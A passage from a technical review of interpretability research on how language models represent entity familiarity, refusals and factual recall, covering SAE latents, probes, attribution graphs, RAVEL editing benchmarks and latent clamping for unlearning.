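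$$s^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

A latent that fires on every unknown player and no known player scores 1 for players. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find latents that work for all four types, the team ranked them by their lowest score, $\min_t s_{j,t}$. Here is an invented example with two latents:

| Entity type | Latent A | Latent B |
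|---|---|---|
| Players | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Films | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50 |
| Cities | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 |
| Songs | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 | 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Latent B ranks first because latent A, despite its higher average, hardly works for cities. The team also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

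The latents that best distinguished known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The top latent for known entities fires on LeBron James, "Yellow Submarine" and *12 Angry Men*, while the top latent for unknown entities fires on the made-up names Wilson Brown, "Turquoise Submarine" and *20 Angry Men*.

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues ran the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

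| Model | Unknown-entity latent fires | Known-entity latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in Gemma the unknown-entity latent failed to activate on almost half of the new songs. Some of these titles may have appeared in the training data in another context. Even so, a lack of activation in this latent is poor evidence that a model recognises a name.

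The latents might also be reacting to improbable strings of letters, since the unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan" too. The team tested this on web text and found a correlation of at most 0.07 between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given to the token. If the correlation covers all tokens, such a low value would not rule out this explanation. Suppose a latent fires at a constant strength on 0.6% of tokens, as often as Gemma 2 2B's known-entity latent. Even if token probability shifted by a full standard deviation when it fired, the correlation would be only about 0.08.

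Real but obscure names are a better control. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared famous, obscure and invented Polish athletes in four Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used no SAE. It measured how far the activity of an MLP layer is concentrated in a few neurons, with

$$\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and with a related entropy. The better of the two measures told famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUC of 0.97–1.00. It also told obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.70–0.82, although the models presumably knew almost nothing about either group. So familiarity is readable without any help from odd spelling, but a test that uses invented names probably picks up some of both.

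### Steering a chat model towards refusal

Google trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions that it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base model, then used them to steer the chat model on 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a multiple of a latent's dictionary direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message.

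In the 2B model, turning up the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity, and even made the model refuse a question about a well-known player. Turning up the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. Gemma declined a question about Wilson Brown without steering, but made up an attribute for him when the known-entity latent was turned up.

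The team also removed the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no part of the model could add to it. Refusals fell sharply. The latents came from a dictionary for the base model, so the result suggests that chat training connected refusals to a distinction that model had already learned.

The same latents affect how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather a name's tokens into its last token, and later heads copy attributes from there to the position where the answer appears. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later head in the 2B model promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball". The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduces their attention even to a known name, and steering with the known-entity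 latent increases it.

The team compared each top latent with ten random ones over 100 prompts to check the size of this effect. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than the random latent in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly in all ten comparisons for Llama, in nine for Gemma 2 2B, and in only one for Gemma 2 9B, though the 9B model's second-ranked latent did so in nine.

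### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its steps. Their latents come from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to predict a layer's output from its input. For a given prompt, they drew a graph showing which latents raise or lower the activity of others.

When Haiku was used as a plain text predictor and given a sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, it continued with "pickleball". This is a reasonable guess, because such sentences in ordinary text nearly always go on to name a sport. When a user asked the same question in a chat, Haiku replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person.

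Latents that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" latents, so the model refuses by default. Latents for unfamiliar names also promote refusal, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, latents specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" latents, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Latents related to sport can then determine the answer, and the model replies "basketball".

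Several interventions fit this account. Turning up the "known answer" latents on the Batkin question made Haiku name seemingly random sports, including chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. However, activating the "unknown name" latents did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, whereas activating the unknown-entity latent alone made Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a famous player. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strengths far above the latents' normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

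The circuit may explain how a familiar name can lead to a false answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one. On the Karpathy question, some of the "known answer" latents were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Strongly suppressing them made the model refuse. Recognising the name seems to have been enough to turn off the default refusal, even though the model had no correct paper to offer.

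### A latent for uncertainty

A model can recognise Karpathy's name without being able to name one of his papers, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that differ between right and wrong answers. They used chat models and left out questions the model refused. They scored each latent by taking the difference between its average strength before right answers and before wrong ones, then dividing by the standard error of that difference. As before, they kept the latent whose lowest score across entity types was highest.

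The best latent in Gemma 2B, from the generation before Gemma 2, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.732. It was read at a token between the question and the answer, before the model had written anything. In ordinary text, this latent activates where information is missing, for example where the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or a patient's condition was not disclosed. It is called the "unknown" latent, but it is separate from the unknown-entity latents. The result covers only films, cities and songs, because this model refused nearly all questions about players.

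Ordinary probes often score higher, but on different tests. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) used linear probes to predict whether Gemma 2 could recall a particular fact, such as who directed a film, with an AUC of about 0.90. It counted a fact as known if most of the correct answer's classified tokens were among the model's 500 most likely tokens, and as forgotten if most of them were among the least likely 30% of the vocabulary. The model could therefore get a "known" fact wrong, and the test left out many cases in between.

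Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a probe's success depends on the kind of error it has to catch. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together, which is an *associated* error. If it places Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, in Portland, the error has little to do with her name.

To separate the two kinds, the team blocked attention from the name and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They then trained probes on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers:

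| Study | What reads the activation | What it has to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | one latent, Gemma 2B chat | right and wrong answers | 0.73 |
| Tamoyan and colleagues | linear probe, Gemma 2 2B | facts ranked high and facts ranked very low | 0.90 |
| Cheang and colleagues | probe, Llama 3 8B | correct answers and unassociated errors | 0.93 |
| Cheang and colleagues | probe, Llama 3 8B | correct answers and associated errors | 0.69 |

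The single latent was at a disadvantage because the team chose it to work for several entity types, whereas a probe is fitted to the task. Even so, a probe scored no better than this latent when the errors came from associations. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that a detector built on many latents does slightly better than detectors built on ordinary activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies probes to longer answers, where they classify each name or other entity as supported or invented.

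A probe can also get a high AUC from properties of the question alone. If a model usually fails on questions about recent events, a probe that detects the year will predict many of its errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers given only properties of the question, such as its words, length, topic and expected difficulty. On 784 questions put to Qwen3-1.7B, a probe predicting whether the answer would be correct beat the best of these classifiers by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise.

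The result was different for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions. A probe trained on one set of questions kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing the more common class when Kazei tested it on another. One possible reason is that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently but incorrectly. Kazei found no description of a similar step for Qwen3 or Gemma.

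### Familiar names and unknown facts

A model can often recall only some of the facts about an entity. Tamoyan and colleagues found that 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their data were neither completely known nor completely forgotten by Gemma 2 2B. A latent that fires on an entity's name alone gives the same reading for every question about that entity, so it can't show which facts the model can recall.

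In the Bielik models, recognition and correct answers depended very differently on size. Linear probes told famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model, the smallest included. Brzezinka then asked each model five times, in the same words, who each of the 42 famous athletes was. The number for whom all five answers were fully correct rose steeply:

| Parameters | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
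|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Small models often identified the athlete correctly but then added a title they had never won. The strict grading somewhat exaggerates this problem because it also penalised answers that reached the length limit.

It was much harder to predict which of the famous athletes a model would describe correctly. A probe scored 0.93 in one test of the largest model but only 0.58 in a well-balanced test of the smallest. Comparing the meaning of five sampled answers scored up to 0.87, but that figure covers all 126 athletes, so it may partly reflect how familiar the names were.

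Cheang and colleagues found associated errors mostly among the subjects a model should recognise best. They sorted subjects into three groups by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. In the least viewed group, 1% of Llama 3 8B's answers were associated errors and 94% were other errors. In the most viewed group, the shares were 14% and 34%. Associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors in the least viewed group to almost 30% in the most viewed.

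Associated errors are also harder to remove by training. The team fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors while keeping its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and it wrongly refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it to refuse questions with associated errors instead raised refusals on new questions of that kind to only 33%. Both results fit the Karpathy case, in which the activation resembles that of a successful recall because the model draws on something it has learned about the person.

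### What the refusal directions control

If steering along a direction makes a model refuse, the direction could represent an unfamiliar name, or it could represent declining to answer for any reason. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared directions for three reasons to decline: an unknown entity, an ambiguous question and a harmful request. For the first, they wrote 64 pairs of questions that differed only in the name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the fictional *Starlight Reverie*. They took the direction to be the difference between the model's average activations on the questions with known names and those with unknown names.

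In Qwen3-4B, adding or subtracting these directions in the middle layers changed how often the model declined, while random vectors did not. But each direction also changed refusals given for the other reasons, and the directions shared a component. A direction computed from unknown names in a chat model therefore partly reflects declining in general. This is less of a worry for the Gemma latents, since they came from a dictionary for the base model, but their effect on refusals could still depend on an overlap with such a component.

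Kazei's experiments raise a further doubt, about what counts as a refusal. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei tried a probe's direction, a latent from one of the dictionaries by Deng and colleagues, and a direction found by optimisation. The three were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet adding a vector along any of them, no longer than the activation itself, made the model start like a refusal in most cases where it had invented an answer. Only about a third of these responses continued as refusals, and in the rest the model went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening, without changing its activations directly, led to just as many complete refusals.

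Pushing the other way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins and to have little effect on the facts the model can supply. Kazei also looked for a latent that marks invented answers and found none. Kazei attributes this to Qwen3-1.7B attempting an answer by default and inventing one when the fact is missing. That would make it unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses by default. But a dictionary can lack a latent for something the model represents, which could also explain why Kazei found none.

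*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses recognition latents in a method for making a model forget a chosen entity, such as Harry Potter. Making a model treat a name as unknown would not by itself erase facts about the entity from its weights.

### Whether this amounts to self-knowledge

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues define self-knowledge as a model's internal representations of its own capabilities. They write in the paper that the latents suggest models "might have" it, while the abstract on the conference's website says the latents show that models "can have" it. They also warn that this kind of awareness may be specific to recalling facts.

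The steering results are weaker evidence than they appear from the refusal rates, because the edits were very large. The team added a vector about twice as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, the sum is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as long as the original activation and has a cosine of 0.45 with it. The model probably never produces such activations without an edit, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an edit can change an answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

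Smaller edits can also work, but less reliably. Without an edit, Gemma 2 2B answered that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. The unknown-entity latent made it decline at less than half the usual strength, but at a strength within the usual range, the model replied with a remark about a professional soccer player of that name. In Kazei's tests of the same model with a different direction, 87% of replies that began as refusals became complete refusals when the added vector was longer than the activation, but only 30–40% did when it was shorter.

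Two other results from Ferrando and colleagues are more convincing because they did not need such large edits. Removing the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals, which suggests that the model normally relies on it, although removing a direction from the whole model may also remove other things that lie along it. In Gemma, the experiments that compared effects on attention with those of random latents used a quarter or less of the strength used in the refusal experiments.

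Steering changed refusals less in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, than in Gemma 2 2B, and in Llama the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals at all. Two sizes of Gemma are too few to establish a trend, and the Llama dictionary rebuilt activations poorly in Qian and Scherrer's tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, which suggests that such mechanisms are not limited to very small models.

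Even a model that clearly recognises a name may not act on that recognition. Brzezinka examined 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them obscure or invented, and found only two refusals and one hedged answer. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of Kazei's questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. It never refused the questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Its refusals seem to depend more on a cue such as a recent year than on its own lack of knowledge.

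Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering moved these answers in the expected direction, but the known-entity latent had only a slight effect.

The labels don't establish exactly what the latents detect. They are usefully based on Gemma's own answers, so they reflect what this model can recall rather than what people generally know. But a model can guess a film's genre or a city's country from the name, and it can recognise a song without recalling its attributes in Wikidata. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Dropping entities for which Gemma gave one right answer also makes the groups easier to separate.

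A model usually knows most about famous things, so a latent that only detects fame would get a high separation score. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognised better. Each model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely the names were known across a panel of models, but about zero with its own record on the entities it demonstrably knew. Latents might still track a model's own knowledge better than these written answers do. A direct test would compare equally famous names that a model has and hasn't learned about, or teach it facts about an invented person and see whether the unknown-entity latent stops firing.

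## What dictionaries show about how facts are stored and recalled

Anthropic's dictionary of 4 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet has one that fires on texts about Rosalind Franklin. Templeton and colleagues show some of the examples that activate it most strongly, including a mention of her X-ray image, a claim that Watson and Crick probably stole her research, and a question about why she never received the Nobel Prize. The facts about Franklin in these examples come from the people who wrote the texts, so the examples don't show what Claude could tell a user about her.

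The latent shows that Claude represents something specific to Franklin when it reads about her, whereas the recognition latents fire on familiar names of every kind. But it gives only one number per token, and a model that had learned only that her name tends to appear near the word "X-ray" might have a latent that looks just as good.

Reading several latents together only partly helps. If latents for Paris, France and capital cities all fire on a sentence, the sentence may be stating that Paris is the capital of France, denying it, or asking whether it is true. A latent for negation might fire too, but a reader couldn't tell from the list of active latents what the negation applies to.

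A stored fact is more like a rule than a latent. The rule is in the model's weights, and it makes the layers produce "Paris" when the activations represent France and a request for its capital. An SAE analyses only activations, so to study recall, researchers need a prompt that makes the model use the fact. They can then see which latents become active as the model works out the answer.

### The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played

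Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To reach the answer, Sacramento, a person would probably think of the Los Angeles Lakers, then Los Angeles, then California, none of which the prompt mentions. The team looked for these steps in their smallest dictionary, which has about a million latents for the model's middle layer.

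Many latents are active at every token, so the team needed to find the ones that affect the answer. They measured the difference $m$ between Claude's scores for "Sacramento" and for "Albany", its most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals. The direct test is ablation, which sets one latent to zero at one token and records how much $m$ falls. Each latent at each token needs a separate run of the model, so testing 200 active latents at each of 15 tokens would take 3,000 runs.

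*Attribution* estimates all these effects at once:

$$a_i = f_i(x)\; d_i^\top\, \nabla_x m$$

The gradient $\nabla_x m$ shows how $m$ changes with small changes in the activation $x$. Multiplying it by the dictionary direction $d_i$ gives the effect of a small change along that direction. Multiplying again by the strength $f_i(x)$ scales this effect to the latent's whole contribution.

The estimate is exact only if the later layers respond in proportion to the change. Suppose $m$ rises with the strength of a California latent but stops rising at 3, and the latent has a strength of 5. A small change in strength then has no effect on $m$, so the attribution is zero, although removing the latent would lower $m$ by 3. In the team's case studies, the attributions and the measured effects of removing latents had a correlation of 0.8.

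The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The five with the highest attribution scores were the same, in a slightly different order.

Ranking latents by strength would have hidden most of this. Across the prompt, the Lakers latent was only the 70th strongest, the California latent the 97th and the Los Angeles latent the 162nd. Three of the ten strongest latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution scores. The strongest latents on a prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how the model reaches its answer.

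To check whether these latents matter for any question about Bryant, the researchers asked for his team's biggest rival, with "Boston" as the expected answer. The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivals and competitors. The California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as one would expect if Claude uses them to find the capital.

None of this establishes the order of the steps. All five latents come from the same layer, where activations don't feed into each other, so none can have caused another. Claude may have gone from Bryant to the Lakers to Los Angeles to California. Or it may have linked Bryant to California directly in an early layer and retrieved the Lakers separately.

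Nor does ablation reveal how a latent has its effect. Liu and Deng point out that a dictionary direction can change where the next layer's attention heads look. For head $h$, they compute

$$q_i = \mathrm{norm}(d_i)\,W_Q^{(h)}, \qquad k_i = \mathrm{norm}(d_i)\,W_K^{(h)}$$

The first vector describes how the latent changes what its own token attends to, and the second describes how it changes whether later tokens attend to that token. The Bryant latent could therefore help by providing information about Bryant or by making later tokens attend to the name.

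Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used a different wrong answer as the baseline, they sometimes found latents for trivia questions or geography in general. On some other prompts they found only latents for the input or the output, and they suspect that the intermediate steps took place before or after the middle layer.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A method that covers every layer can reveal more about the order of steps in recall. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million latents across all the model's layers. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

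The residual stream is a sum, so the direct effect of one latent on a later one is easy to calculate. Leaving aside rescaling, latent $i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to the stream, and latent $j$ reads the stream with its encoder row $r_j$. At the same token, latent $i$ therefore changes the pre-activation of latent $j$ by

$$f_i\,(r_j^\top d_i)$$

A Dallas latent with strength 3 adds 1.5 to the pre-activation of a Texas latent if $r_j^\top d_i$ is 0.5. For effects between tokens, the team used Haiku's attention patterns on that prompt. They drew the contributions as arrows in an *attribution graph* and grouped latents with related meanings by hand.

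Unlike the strength $f_i$, $r_j^\top d_i$ is the same for every prompt. A fixed number linking Dallas to Texas is closer to a stored fact than anything in an ordinary SAE. However, it comes from the transcoder's weights, not Haiku's, so it is evidence about Haiku only to the extent that the transcoder approximates Haiku well.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital, and this group and the Texas latents together promote "Austin". The graph also has a shorter path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

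The team tested the graph on Haiku itself by setting groups of latents to a negative multiple of their original strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group for naming a capital but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When the team suppressed the group for naming a capital, Haiku continued with something that was not a capital.

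They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found a group of latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the original Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This swap is stronger evidence than an ablation because it produced the specific new answer predicted. An edit that only damaged the activation could stop Haiku from answering "Austin", but it would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use its representation of the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on that step, since a strong enough edit could override the shortcut. Some other swaps needed larger edits, particularly when the inserted place was not a US state.

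The graphs have other gaps. They treat attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to "Dallas", and they include error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also guaranteed, because the editing method fixes activations up to a chosen layer and so forces latents before that layer to change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in Haiku's answers. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

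In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the latents using only their descriptions. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step prompts about capitals. Finding such a group doesn't prove that the answer depended on that step. In the experiments on Gemma 3 described in the first section, the capital was often readable no later than the country it was supposed to depend on.

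### Changing a city's country but not its continent

Replacing Texas with California changes everything that depends on the state. It is harder to change one fact about a thing and leave its other facts alone. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests this. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used it to ask whether a city's country and its continent can be separated in GPT-2 small. Their test works as follows:

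1. Choose cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 gives correctly after five worked examples in the prompt. There were 40.
2. Take two of them, such as Toronto and Tokyo, and record the latent strengths at each name.
3. Copy some of Tokyo's strengths into Toronto's list, and let GPT-2 continue from the edited activation.
4. Check whether GPT-2 now places Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

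A trained mask $\mu$, with one entry per latent, decides which strengths to copy:

$$f = (1-\mu)\odot f_{\text{Toronto}} + \mu \odot f_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Training pushes each entry of $\mu$ towards 0 (keep) or 1 (copy), using examples of the desired answers. A second mask learns to do the opposite, moving Toronto to Asia but keeping it in Canada. The score is the average of the country accuracy and the continent accuracy.

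Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public SAEs. One came from OpenAI, one from Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo, which had trained them to preserve the model's output as well. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of mask on single coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. As an upper reference point they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns new directions for this particular task from the same labelled examples. In the table, the first score in each pair is for changing the country and the second for changing the continent:

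| What the mask selects from | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| Single coordinates | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 |

The OpenAI dictionary roughly matched the single coordinates, and the other three did worse. All four dictionaries performed far below DAS. This is a poor result for SAEs, because there is little reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything.

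But the coordinates may not have separated the two facts either. At layer 1, the mask for changing the country copied 89% of the coordinates. GPT-2 then gave the new country 96% of the time but kept the old continent only 46% of the time. The mask for changing the continent copied 12%, and GPT-2 kept the country 97% of the time but gave the desired continent only 48% of the time. Copying every coordinate in the first case and none in the second would give about the same results if roughly 47% of the pairs of cities share a continent. An edit that did nothing would then score about 73 on the continent task. The OpenAI dictionary's results follow the same pattern.

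A score well below that level means the edit did harm. Part of the harm probably came from reconstruction. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced GPT-2's layer 1 activations with the Bloom SAE's unedited reconstruction, the model gave the right answer only about half the time. Adding the reconstruction error back after the edit would have avoided this. Reconstruction can't be the whole explanation, because at layer 5 the Apollo reconstructions preserved 61–84% of the answers and still led to the lowest scores.

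The DAS result shows that some directions control the two answers almost independently. An SAE could in principle have learned them, but DAS had a large advantage because its training examples were labelled for this task and involved the same 40 cities as the test. DAS's success also doesn't prove that GPT-2 normally uses these directions, as the artificial model of Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrates.

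### Newer results on RAVEL

Later tests on larger models narrow the gap between latents and coordinates. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested a city's country, continent and language in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The figures below are percentages of correct results for Gemma 2, averaged over layers:

| What the edit copies | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75 | 57 | 62 |
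| Selected coordinates | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| Selected principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 |
| The whole activation | 48 | 49 | 45 |

Half of the test prompts require the answer to change and half require it to stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 50. SAE latents scored 1 to 4 points lower than coordinates in Gemma, and 3 or 4 points lower in Llama. At Gemma's best layer, latents scored one point higher for both continent and language but nine points lower for country. These SAEs are more fairly described as offering no improvement than as doing much worse.

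DAS may not be the upper limit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that methods with non-linear components did substantially better in later entries to the same benchmark. This suggests that single linear directions are not always the best units for locating a piece of knowledge. But these methods, like DAS, learn from labelled examples, so the results don't show that an unsupervised dictionary could do as well.

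In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 dictionaries and used RAVEL to compare types of SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka type scored highest within the usual range of active latents. Scores kept improving beyond 400 active latents, far more than most researchers would choose. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on active latents forces several concepts into one latent, as in the earlier "red car" example. A dictionary that works well for reading a short list of concepts may therefore be less suited to editing one fact at a time.

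RAVEL scores are repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The scores averaged 0.706, with a standard deviation of 0.001, on a scale where an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. This repeatability does not show that the score measures a dictionary's quality. Chanin could check some other tests against artificial data with known features, but not RAVEL, which needs a real language model to edit.

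Three results give reason for doubt. Korznikov and colleagues forced a dictionary to stay close to its random starting directions, and with 320 active latents it scored up to 0.78, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary trained on a hundredth of the usual data scored 0.556, compared with 0.584 for one trained on the full amount. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduced splitting and absorption but left RAVEL scores about the same.

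The mask probably explains much of this. It is trained on labelled examples to select which latents to copy, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of directions contains many useful combinations, even if few of the directions are right individually. A good RAVEL score therefore shows that some combination of latents can change a city's country without changing its language, but not that a reader could find a latent labelled "country of this city" and do the same with it.

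### Suppressing latents to remove knowledge

If latents carry a model's knowledge of a subject, switching them off might remove that knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method that Farrell and colleagues proposed in 2024 to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. Researchers select the latents that fire much more often on biology texts than on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents fires, they set it to a negative value. They then check whether the model gets worse at questions about hazardous biology and stays as good at other subjects.

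Clamping a latent at a negative value is a stronger edit than ablation, because a latent is never negative on its own. If a latent has strength 3, ablation subtracts three times its direction, while clamping it at −20 subtracts 23 times its direction. The larger edit can overwhelm related information that other latents or the reconstruction error still carry. It is also more likely to disturb harmless text on which the latent fires.

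Farrell and colleagues found the method less effective than existing ones at making a model forget hazardous biology. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports low scores, between 0.015 and 0.168, for dictionaries trained on various amounts of data. A higher score means more forgetting with fewer side effects. Such tests have been narrow so far. Gemma 2 2B, the main model in *SAEBench*, did well enough on only one of the available question sets for researchers to measure a loss of knowledge.

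The method selects latents for a subject, but the aim is to remove only certain facts within it. A latent for viruses may fire both on a dangerous procedure and on advice about vaccination. Because of splitting and absorption, a latent that seems to cover the subject may also fail to fire on some relevant texts.

Some later methods, from 2025 and 2026, first check whether a prompt is about the unwanted subject and apply the suppression only if it is, which limits the damage elsewhere. Others use latents to guide further training, so the model can forget the subject without an SAE running alongside it. The method in the previous section that makes a model treat Harry Potter as an unknown name is one of these.

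The difference between storing a fact and recalling it matters when judging whether the fact has been removed. Clamping latents while the model runs doesn't change its weights, so the model can recall the facts again once the clamping stops. Training changes the weights, but it may only teach the model not to retrieve facts it still stores. Correct answers can therefore drop whether the facts are gone or are just no longer retrieved.

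### What is encoded, used and stored

The experiments support different claims about what a model knows:

| Experiment | Encoded in the activation | Used for the answer | Stored in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Franklin latent | something specific to her | not tested | no particular fact tested |
| Kobe Bryant prompt | the Lakers, Los Angeles and California | each latent affects the score for "Sacramento" | some link from Bryant to California |
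| Dallas prompt | Texas | swapping the state changes the capital | links from Dallas to Texas and from both states to their capitals |
| RAVEL | country and continent, partly separable | edits change answers, perhaps by an unusual route | not located |
| Clamping biology latents | the subject of the text | suppression can lower accuracy | unchanged |

Claude's weights must connect Bryant with California in some way, since the California latent fired on a prompt that mentioned neither the state nor any place in it. When no such latent fires, the weights may still contain the connection. The prompt may not have required the fact, the dictionary may have no latent for that step, or the step may have happened at another layer.

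Even when the inference works, it doesn't show where the model stores the fact. The connection between Bryant and California could be in any layer before the one the SAE reads, or spread over several. To find it, researchers have to trace the computation back through those layers, or change the weights and see what the model can no longer recall. They would need to try several kinds of question, because the model can use different weights for the same fact in different tasks.

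## Whether neurons or written descriptions read the same knowledge better

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and the dictionary only approximates the model. Neurons are already part of the model, but researchers turned to dictionaries because they had found neurons too hard to read. According to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer transformer in 2023, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

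In 2026 several groups argued that this judgement was wrong, or at least no longer held. Others trained language models to describe whole activations in sentences, without using a dictionary.

### The original case against neurons

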